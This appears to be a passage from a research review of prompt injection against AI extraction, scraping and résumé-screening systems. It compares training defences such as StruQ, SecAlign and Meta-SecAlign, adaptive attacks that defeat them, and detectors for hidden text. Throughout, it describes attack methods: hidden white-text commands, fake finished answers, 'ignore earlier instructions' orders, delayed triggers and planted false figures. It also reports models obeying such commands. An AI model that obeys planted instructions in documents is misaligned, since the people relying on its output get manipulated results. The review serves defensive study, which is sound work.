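In rewording, the model paraphrases the page in one query and extracts the information from its paraphrase in a second. Changing the wording is meant to weaken the command. On unprotected pages the only drawback was the extra query, but on protected pages the method recovered only 18% of the email addresses. The study does not examine the paraphrases. Rewording probably recovered so few addresses because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false details and the claim that the true ones are fake, and a model may also obey the command while paraphrasing.

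Re-splitting, which the study calls retokenization, breaks words into smaller pieces so that the model receives different tokens. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. The text planted here is plain English, so a model that can still read the broken-up profile can also read the broken-up command. Retokenization raised accuracy for email addresses on protected pages only to 22%, and lowered it on unprotected pages from 93% to 48%. The study's printed example separates the pieces with an at sign, which may explain why accuracy fell so much for email addresses but hardly changed for phone numbers.

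The other five countermeasures are delimiters and reminders like those Indeed tested on résumés. Quotation marks recovered nothing and nearly halved the accuracy for email addresses on unprotected pages. The random string did best. It recovered 48% of email addresses and raised the education score to 59%, compared with 76% on unprotected pages.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the countermeasures have limited effectiveness, citing re-splitting's 22% as an example. That conclusion looks too favourable to the page's owner, given the random string's 48%. An operator who collects addresses from thousands of pages might be content with half of them, even without knowing which half is correct. The researchers also did not combine countermeasures or try them on GPT-4, the model for which the protection had looked strongest.

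They left out detectors, arguing that a scraper that knows a page contains planted text still cannot tell the true details from the false ones. This is reasonable for a scraper that has discarded the page's styling, but one that keeps it can compare the colour of each sentence with its background. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic check of this sort on real pages and found 2,397 planted instructions with too little contrast to read. The test pages also all carried the same false email address, so a scraper could have spotted it more simply by comparing its results across pages. A careful owner could avoid this by inventing different details.

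### Scrapers that render the page

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could give the model a screenshot instead of the page's text. White text on a white background does not appear in a screenshot, so the model would never receive it. They did not test this, but GPT-4 read 96% of the email addresses in their images of personal details, which suggests what such a scraper could achieve. They put the cost of one field at $0.013 from an image and $0.009 from text, so cost would not be much of an obstacle. Giving the model only what a person would see can also protect a system that reads Office and PDF files.

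An operator also doesn't need much skill. Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, tested ready-made tools on 35 websites and found that novices can now scrape complex sites that they once couldn't have. In one of the two workflows tested, an agent navigates the site and extracts the data itself.

Invisible text can still reach an agent that uses a browser. Many agents read the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers build for screen readers and similar software. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) showed that text planted in a page's HTML can reach an agent through this tree and hijack its behaviour. Text that matches its background can stay in the tree, so hiding text this way may protect a page from an agent that reads the tree but not from one that works from screenshots.

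The planted text can also mislead some visitors. Liu and colleagues note that a screen reader may read it aloud, so a blind visitor could hear that the owner's real phone number is fake. A visitor who asks an AI assistant for the number could receive the false one. To defend against models that read screenshots, the researchers suggest changes to the page's appearance that are too small for people to notice but that mislead a model. They did not test this idea.

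### Real pages and newer models

Some site owners already use planted text for this purpose. Khodayari and colleagues searched about 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 2,141 instructions on 1,501 hosts were meant to restrict the automated use of personal information. About half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. A scraper that gives its model only the page's text would not pass those instructions on.

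Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted instructions, which served many different purposes, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. They presented each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot from a browser and 0.2% on the server's raw response. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to the missing markup, which would have shown that the instruction was hidden. The difference is also partly due to full HTML and raw responses being too long for some models. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones ended in errors.

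Small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of all runs and closed-source models, such as OpenAI's, in 0.6%. The closed-source models also pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are far below those in the extraction benchmark, but the two tests differ in more than the age of the models. Liu and colleagues wrote their text to answer the scraper's exact questions. Many instructions on real pages are crude requests, such as for a string of random numbers, which a model can easily ignore when writing a summary.

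No one appears to have repeated the extraction benchmark on models from 2025 or 2026. Better resistance to injection would help scrapers as much as employers, because a model that ignores commands in a résumé will also ignore the command in a protected home page. The page's owner would then have to rely on the false details. GPT-5 still accepted most of the invented jobs that Mu and colleagues added to applicants' profiles, even with a warning. But an invented job can extend a work history without contradicting it, whereas a false email address conflicts with the true one on the same page.

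## Models trained to treat document text as data

Warnings and delimiters do not change the model itself, but a developer with access to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, can train it further so that commands in a document have less effect. Much of the published work on this comes from Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, who developed StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign with colleagues. All three methods require the application to specify which part of the input to trust. This is easy in extraction, because the developer wrote the instruction and everything else is the document.

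### Reserved markers

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to an old telephone fraud. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a tone on the voice line, so a caller who played the same tone could make calls for free. Phone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, and StruQ attempts a similar separation for language models.

The application gives the instruction and the document separately to a small program, the front end, which joins them into one string. The front end puts a marker before the instruction, another before the document and a third where the answer should start. These markers are new tokens that the developer adds to the model's vocabulary and uses for nothing else.

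Before joining the parts, the front end deletes any text in the document that would turn into a marker. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join the two halves of another. It also deletes double hash signs, because the researchers found that fake markers made from them sometimes worked. Some parsers use double hash signs for headings, so an extraction system could lose a little of the document's structure.

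The model then has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues built training examples for this without writing any attacks by hand. They started with a public dataset in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added the instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake answer, with fake markers, before the added instruction. Examples without data stayed as they were. The target was always the answer to the original instruction, so the model learned to ignore instructions after the document marker.

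For the test, the researchers planted a command to print a particular word in 208 tasks and counted how often the model obeyed.

| Attack | Llama-7B before | Llama-7B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Imitation of a finished answer | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
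| Text computed from the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Even before the training, plain commands rarely worked on these small models, while the imitation worked almost every time. The filter alone does not explain why the imitation stopped working, because the success rate of imitations with slightly altered markers also fell, from 96% to at most 1%.

GPT-4 assessed ordinary performance by comparing each model's answers to 805 tasks with those of an older OpenAI model. The share of the model's answers that GPT-4 preferred went from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral.

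In 68% of the attacks that a second language model refined against StruQ, the planted command was closely related in meaning to the real task. StruQ's training examples used unrelated instructions. This is a risk for extraction, where a planted command would naturally relate to the task, such as a command in an invoice about the total.

### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ minimises the usual training loss, a number that falls as the model improves:

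L = −log p(y_w | s)

Here s is the whole input, including the planted command, and y_w is the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this loss is incomplete because it makes the right answer more likely without specifying which answer to avoid. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L answers of length L, so training can raise the probability of the right answer while the attacker's answer remains fairly likely.

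SecAlign trains a model on two answers to each input. For example, the instruction might ask for a recipe and the data might name an omelette, but the data also contains an injected question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer, y_w, gives an omelette recipe, while the rejected answer, y_l, responds to the yoga question. Both answers already exist in the public dataset, so a program can build the pairs by joining strings.

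The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that developers commonly use to adjust models to people's preferences:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | s) / π_ref(y_w | s)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | s) / π_ref(y_l | s)] )

- π_θ(y | s) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y. The θ stands for its weights, which the training changes.
- π_ref(y | s) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training. Each fraction therefore shows how much more or less likely an answer has become.
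- The first logarithm grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the second falls when the rejected answer becomes less likely. Either change enlarges the difference.
- β sets how strongly a given change counts. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the recipe by 2 and lowers that of the yoga answer by 18, the difference is 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. Further changes reduce the loss very little, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour. A simpler loss, log p(y_l | s) − log p(y_w | s), does not level off in this way and tends to produce incoherent text.

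StruQ lowered the average log-probability of rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300, in an experiment with Llama-7B.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. SecAlign did not lower either model's score for ordinary answers, while StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points.

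These tests counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with the planted word, so they would miss cases where the model did its real task first and then followed the command. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that this happens often. Its evaluation of SecAlign on the same tasks found attack success rates of 38% for plain commands and 22% for orders to ignore earlier instructions. An output schema leaves little room for a second answer, though the attacker's value could still end up in a later field.

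### Ranked sources of instructions

OpenAI proposed a related method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The paper compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes ranking the sources of instructions so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The developer's system message ranks first, then the user's message, then tool results. StruQ's instruction and document correspond roughly to the user's message and tool results.

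OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples of conflicts between the ranks, and later used the method in GPT-4o mini. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini data as a tool result, orders to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 1% of the time. They could not test their optimised attacks, which need access to the model's weights. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and includes the severity of each violation in a preference loss. The extra levels matter more for software agents than for a system that only has to distinguish its own instruction from a document.

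Training a model to give a type of message low priority does not guarantee that such messages will have little influence on it. When Gros and Gleave had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mark maths answers, it was easier to mislead through tool messages than through user messages.

### Meta's open models

Published results for SecAlign came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short, general tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, which tests models on office work using tools such as email and file storage, the model then completed 6.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%.

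One cause was that SecAlign had always put the planted commands at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the commands at the beginning instead.

The second change is that Meta-SecAlign uses answers the model itself generated before the training. Its response to the clean data becomes y_w, and its response to the planted instruction alone becomes y_l. SecAlign's answers came from an old OpenAI model, and part of the training went into imitating that model's style. Answers from the much stronger GPT-5 gave worse protection than the model's own, apparently because they differed from its style.

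The next table compares the results with those of two commercial models. In the first three rows, lower figures are better.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to print a word obeyed | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Extra question in the data answered | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Command to misuse a tool obeyed | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
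| Ordinary office tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

The 2.7-point drop in web tasks was the largest loss across eight measures of ordinary performance. The gain in office tasks is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to use its tools properly before the training. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost about two points on the same tasks.

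The extra questions are the 9,160 test cases of Zverev and colleagues, such as the one about a group of crows. In this test, researchers presented each question in six ways and counted a success if any of them worked. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered most of these harmless questions but almost never followed commands to misuse a tool. The comparison with Meta-SecAlign is loose, because commercial services may include hidden safeguards and handle data differently. Still, a planted request for a higher number in one field probably resembles a harmless question more than an attempted theft. Extraction developers should therefore be wary of low attack rates in tests of agents.

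Training a model to ignore instructions could also make it worse at reading them, which would be a problem for contracts and letters full of requests. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the model rewrite 804 imperative sentences more concisely. Llama rewrote 19.8% of them correctly before the training and 78.9% after it, as judged by another language model. The original model had often followed the instruction instead of rewriting it.

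Meta has released the 70-billion-parameter model and a smaller 8-billion-parameter one, both licensed for commercial use. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested the larger model in 2,002 AgentDojo episodes. Commands meant to take effect immediately succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without the training and in none with it. Commands designed to take effect after a later message from the user still succeeded in 11.8% of episodes with the training. By then the command was part of the conversation's history, and the message that triggered it came from a trusted source. Delayed commands might therefore work against a system that asks a series of questions about a contract in the same conversation, but a system that reads each document once and returns a record has no later message to trigger them.

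### Attacks adjusted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported the most damaging test of these methods. The researchers were mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and included Chawin Sitawarin, who had worked on StruQ. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose and adjusted the attacks for each defence, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

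StruQ failed in every case tested. For Meta-SecAlign, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adjusted ones. Two other defences, marking the untrusted text and repeating the task after it, had each held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but adjusted attacks succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Three of four detectors missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth missed 71%.

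In one test, Nasr and colleagues evaded DataSentinel, a detector based on a simple test instruction. Their attack made a model that was supposed to classify the sentiment of a text classify it as spam or normal instead. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

These percentages measure what a determined attacker can achieve with a great deal of computing power. They are not a forecast of how many dishonest invoices will get through, since a supplier who learns only whether a payment arrived has much less information than the researchers had. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not assess how hard each defence was to break, and caution against ranking defences by these figures. Open models do give attackers an advantage, though, because anyone can download one and practise attacks on it in private.

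The competition results are harder to dismiss on the grounds that the attacks require too many resources. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every scenario, despite having limited information about the system they were attacking.

### The defenders' replies

Chen and colleagues accept the result, writing in a revised version of their paper that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is "not solved". In their own test, attack text computed from the model's internals succeeded on 47.1% of tasks with the 70-billion-parameter model, down from 98.1% before the training. The attack succeeded less often against the smaller model, on 20.7% of tasks.

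Nasr and colleagues had pointed to a remedy from research on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed and lasting gains have come only from generating new attacks against the model while it trains. *SecPO* (2026), from the Berkeley group, does this for prompt injection. At each step, one language model proposes several versions of a planted command, the model being trained responds to them, and another model picks the version that worked best. The model being trained then learns from that version. Training a model with 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, while Meta-SecAlign needs less than half an hour on eight H100s for a model of the same size. The researchers have published the attacks they generated so other developers can train on them with less computation.

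*SecOPD* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and receives guidance on each token, instead of one preference between two whole answers. Against PISmith, an automated adaptive attack, Qwen3.6-27B failed 9.0% of the time with this training and 94.0% of the time with Meta-SecAlign's. These results come from the defence's own developers, and a new attack could succeed more often, as happened with Meta-SecAlign.

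Commercial developers are also training their models against automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, describes an attacking model that improved through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. OpenAI used this attacker in training GPT-5.6, which it calls "highly robust to prompt injections". An outside test, like the one Gros and Gleave ran on GPT-5.4, would be stronger evidence than the company's judgement of its own product. OpenAI also notes that GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations and on inputs that combine text with images, and the second gap matters for extraction systems that send pages as images.

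### False content without a command

All of these methods train a model to ignore commands in documents, so the training does not apply to a false total that appears without a command. A model that records €6,180 is still answering the association's question faithfully.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, provide the closest test of how much the training helps. They studied systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, and planted documents designed to produce a chosen false answer. Some of these contained a command to give that answer, while others, made with PoisonedRAG, stated it as fact. For one collection of 2.68 million documents, the table gives the share of questions that received the false answer and the share of retrieved documents that were planted.

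| Planted text | Share of retrieved documents | No defence | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 94.8% | 95% | 40% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 80.8% | 95% | 51% |
| Imitation of a finished answer | 73.6% | 85% | 39% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 98.0% | 88% | 61% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 97.4% | 91% | 70% |

Meta-SecAlign lowered the success rate of commands by 44 to 55 points and that of PoisonedRAG's false statements by 21 to 27. The false statements had an advantage in that they filled nearly all of the search results, leaving the model little else to read. This can't explain the whole difference, because the plain commands filled almost as many of the results and still lost far more of their effect.

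Even the plain commands succeeded 40% of the time, well above the rates in Meta-SecAlign's own tests. Each command contained both the question and the false answer, so a model that did not obey the command could probably still treat the answer as information. A command to record a total of €6,180 could mislead a model in the same way, because it puts that number next to the word "total" in the document.

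Detectors are similarly weak against false claims. DataSentinel missed between 19% and 70% of the documents with commands, depending on the attack, and over 97% of those from PoisonedRAG, which contain false claims instead. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) attributes this to the detector looking for text that diverts the model from its task, which a false claim doesn't do.

The same paper cites a case in which eight models reviewed computer code containing added comments that falsely said it had already passed a security audit. The models reached much the same verdicts as they had without the comments. They could check the claim against the code itself, whereas a model that reads a total from an invoice can check it only if the invoice also lists the individual charges.

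Developers could try to extend the preference loss to false content, but they would need to know which answer to prefer. An attacker may add a false second total to an invoice, but an honest supplier may also add a second total to correct a mistake. The two invoices could have the same wording but require different answers, so training on the text alone could not teach a model which total to record.

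Standard evaluations can also miss the problem. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) notes that common tests of retrieval systems measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text, but not whether the text is sound. The paper's detector found every planted instruction but almost none of the small edits in place, such as swapping one name for another. If the joiner changes €4,180 to €6,180 throughout the invoice, the document does not contradict itself.

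## Hidden text in 200,000 real résumés

Most hidden text in real résumés also contains no command. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ for hidden text and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They measured how often applicants plant such text and what they write, rather than how often it changes a label, which Indeed's experiment had measured.

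One set of résumés, from July 2024 to November 2025, came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. An older and more varied set, from July 2019 to December 2025, came from applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and sort applications. hireEZ removed names, contact details and personal links before the analysis.

| | Matching product | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
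| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Data injection, share of flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instruction injection, share of flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |

These shares imply about 140 résumés with a hidden command, or one in 1,400. A language model sorted the hidden passages into the two kinds, and the study reports no human check of its sorting. The Independent reports a similar overall figure from Greenhouse, another hiring platform, which estimates that 1% of applications contain "resume hacks", a category that includes AI prompts.

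### Why applicants hide skills

The hidden text contained skills, work experience, qualifications, requirements copied from job advertisements, or a mixture of these. Skills were the most common in both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reflects how screening software works. Many systems first divide a résumé into fields, such as skills, experience and education, and then match keywords in those fields against the job's requirements. Suppose an employer wants eight skills and an applicant's visible résumé mentions five. Adding the other three in white text raises the match from five skills to all eight. A hidden command to recommend the applicant doesn't fit any of the fields, so the system will probably discard it before ranking anyone.

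A hidden skill can also influence a system that gives the whole résumé to a language model, so the applicant doesn't need to know which kind of system the employer uses. GPT-5 readily accepted invented jobs, even after a warning, which suggests that hidden text can work on these systems too.

The explanation is a hypothesis, because nobody asked the applicants. It fits the study's older résumés, which already contained hidden skills and job requirements in 2019, before language models were common in screening. Those applicants were probably targeting conventional keyword searches. It also fits the newer dataset, where commands make up a larger share of the hidden text, as one would expect if applicants were adapting to language models.

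About 60% of the commands combined several techniques, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions followed by a favourable verdict. Another 28% were simple requests. Zhang and colleagues found none of the computed, often meaningless strings that researchers have used to defeat models trained to resist injection. They conclude that detectors for ordinary, readable attacks are still useful. However, their method might have missed some computed strings, because it relies on a model to judge whether hidden text is deliberate, and a meaningless string can look like a file-conversion error.

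### Rules first, then a model

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both in its products. The Hybrid Cascade Detector begins with four rules, which a program applies to every piece of text in the PDF:

- **Font size.** The program flags text below a threshold, such as 4 points.
- **Colour distance.** Each colour has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The program compares the text with its background using d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²) and flags any distance below 15. Black on white gives about 442. Near-white text with all three values at 250 gives about 9 on a white page.
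- **Pixel variance.** The program draws the region as an image and calculates the standard deviation of the pixels' brightness. A value below 3.0 means that the region is almost uniform, even though the file has text there.
- **Ink density.** The program counts the pixels that differ from the background. If they make up less than 1.5% of the region, the text leaves almost no mark on the page.

The last two rules use the rendered page, so they can catch text hidden by something other than its colour setting, such as transparency.

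Only about 2% of résumés contain a passage that triggers a rule. The detector sends these passages to a language model (GPT-5 in the study), which judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The detector flags a résumé if the model judges at least one of its passages to be manipulation.

This second step is necessary because honest applicants' files can also contain invisible text. Design templates use decorative words in the background colour, and conversion tools leave fragments of watermarks. But the model in this step reads text that the applicant wrote, so an applicant could try to influence its judgement with a hidden command. The study did not test this, or how the detector performs against applicants who know its thresholds.

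### The page compared with its text

The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, converts the résumé's pages into images, which show what a recruiter would see, and extracts all the text that a parser can read. It gives both to GPT-5 and, instead of relying on a list of hiding techniques, instructs the model to find text that is missing from the images and judge whether someone hid it on purpose. The model returns the suspicious passages with an explanation.

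In principle this detects extraction divergence directly. In practice it is slow, because the model has to process every page of every résumé.

| | Cascade detector | Image comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Time for about 200,000 résumés | 75 hours | 1,380 hours |
| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

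The image comparison also failed on many files. Of the 83,277 résumés from the matching product, only 62,029 produced valid results from both detectors. About a quarter did not, mainly because the image comparison timed out. The failures were concentrated among very long résumés, especially those with tables, columns or many small blocks of text. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would make each request smaller but require more of them.

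### Checking the results by hand

The two detectors agreed that 61,151 of the 62,029 résumés, or 98.6%, were clean. This agreement is weak evidence of the detectors' quality, since almost all résumés are clean. At least one detector flagged the other 878, and both flagged 517 of these, or 59%.

The researchers then checked samples from each group. They counted a flagged passage as a true positive if it was in the PDF, was invisible or barely visible to a reader, and had content that seemed intended to influence screening.

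| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The cascade detector flagged 793 résumés. If all 517 cases flagged by both methods are real, along with 60% of the other 276, about 683 of its flags are correct, a precision of 86.1%. The image comparison flagged 602. If the same 517 are real, along with 41 of the other 85, 558 of its flags are correct, a precision of 92.7%.

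The cascade detector's false positives were mostly decorative text, watermark fragments, and unusual headers and footers. The image comparison tended to hallucinate, reporting plainly visible text as hidden. This happened mostly with long résumés, where the model had a lot of text to compare with the images.

Recall is harder to estimate. Together the detectors found about 724 real cases. The cascade detector caught 94% of them and the image comparison caught 77%, but these percentages exclude any cases that both missed. The check of 100 supposedly clean résumés found no hidden injections, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. Among 61,151 résumés, 3% would be about 1,800 missed cases, two and a half times as many as the detectors found.

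Zhang and colleagues used the faster cascade detector for the full count of 2,030. They call the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases, but it also flags some files wrongly. At a precision of 86.1%, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags would be correct, or 0.9% of all résumés. That precision comes from the matching product's résumés and might not hold for the older files in the tracking systems. The evidence supports a figure of around 1%, but doesn't establish it as a lower bound.

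### General detectors on 10,000 résumés

An employer might prefer to use a ready-made detector for prompt injection, and the study tested three. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, turned the weakness of language models into a test. Their detector tells a small model to repeat a random key of seven characters and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document. If the key is missing from the output, the detector treats the document as contaminated, on the assumption that a command in it diverted the model. With k for the key, s for the test instruction and g for the small model, the detector flags document d when

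k ∉ g(s ⊕ d)

The developers trained g to be easier to divert than a normal model, because a model that resisted planted commands would repeat the key and miss the attack. They alternated between two steps. In the first, a program searched for planted text that would mislead the application while g still repeated the key. In the second, they trained g to omit the key when given that text but still repeat it when given clean text.

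*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It prompts an ordinary model, such as GPT-4.1, to check whether an input contains an injected prompt and, if so, to copy it out so that a program can delete it. The third detector, PromptGuard, is a small classifier that Meta trained on known attacks. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Model Card* recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the parts separately.

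For the comparison, Zhang and colleagues assembled 100 résumés with hidden injections and 9,900 without. Both of their own detectors had flagged the 100, which a person had confirmed, and had passed the 9,900. Their detectors would therefore score perfectly on this set, so the comparison shows how the general detectors perform but not how much better the new ones are. The next table gives the published precision and recall and the numbers of flags they imply.

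| Detector | Altered résumés flagged (of 100) | Clean résumés flagged (of 9,900) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% | 7% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% | 87% |

DataSentinel has high recall, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct. Since 87 flags were correct, it must have flagged roughly 87/0.009, or 9,700, of the 10,000 résumés. A recruiter who checked every flag would have to read nearly all the résumés.

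DataSentinel did worse than random selection. Of résumés picked at random, 1% would be altered, compared with 0.9% of those that DataSentinel flagged. Even if the published precision was rounded down as far as possible, DataSentinel flagged about 92% of the clean résumés and only 87% of the altered ones.

How much precision suffers when attacks are rare follows from a general formula:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

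Here π is the share of documents that contain an attack, R is recall and F is the share of clean documents that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose π were 1% and DataSentinel kept its recall of 87% while wrongly flagging 1% of clean résumés. Among 10,000 résumés, it would produce 87 correct flags and 99 false ones, for a precision of 47%. To match the cascade detector's precision of 86% at the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about 14 of the 9,900 clean résumés, or 0.14%.

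DataSentinel had produced almost no false positives in its developers' tests, which used short material such as text messages. Other studies also found low rates. Shi and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean tool results in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, and Jin and colleagues found an average of 0.4% across document collections for question answering. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general detectors' poor results to the length of résumés, which can make a short injection hard to detect. That explains missed attacks better than false alarms, although a model trained to be easily diverted might also fail to repeat the key after several pages of ordinary text. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long inputs, similarly found that most detectors either flagged nearly everything or missed the injected prompts.

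PromptGuard's errors changed in the opposite direction. Jin and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged between 31% and 58% of clean documents in three collections, but on hireEZ's résumés it wrongly flagged six in 9,900. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. The original PromptGuard has one label for injections and another for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules), and Meta recommends using both on third-party text. Zhang and colleagues do not report which labels they counted or whether they split long résumés. An employer would need to test any such detector on its own documents, because error rates can differ by a factor of hundreds from those measured on other material.

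### Why the text alone was not enough

PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed most cases because they search for instructions. Meta's documentation for PromptGuard's successor, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, defines prompt injections as inputs that make a model "execute unintended instructions". Shi and colleagues describe injected prompts as instructions that redirect a model to another task. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor missed only 0.13% of such attacks on AgentDojo. But a list of programming tools in a résumé gives no instruction and fits the screening task.

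As with the protected web pages, the parser discards the styling that would expose the hidden list of skills, so a person reading the same text could not pick them out either. The two document-aware detectors succeed because they use the page's appearance.

The low recall may therefore understate how well PromptArmor did at its intended job. If the 100 altered résumés had the same mix as the whole dataset, only about ten contained a command. PromptArmor's seven correct flags could include most of those. The study gives no breakdown by type, so this is a guess.

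DataSentinel is weak against hidden skills as well as false claims. Liu and colleagues report that it becomes less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the application's, and here both are to extract the applicant's skills. Its 87% recall on these résumés doesn't show that it works, because it also flagged almost all the résumés it should have passed.

### A falling rate and a rising number

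From late 2019 to late 2023, the cascade detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés from the tracking systems. The rate jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within the earlier range. In the matching product, the rate fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. According to the study's abstract, prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. This is true of 2024 compared with 2023, but not of 2025.

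The estimated number of altered résumés nevertheless rose. Zhang and colleagues calculated this number by multiplying each month's rate by the total number of résumés hireEZ's matching product received. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article for Duke University, puts the increase at sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025 and presents it as a sign that the practice is spreading quickly. But if the rate fell by a third over that period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold, and a smaller share of applicants hid text.

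Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of being caught caused the later decline, but they did not test either explanation. With about 5,000 résumés sampled each month, a rate of 1% means 50 cases, so chance alone can easily move the monthly rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The mix of job boards, referrals and other sources in the tracking systems may also have changed over the years.

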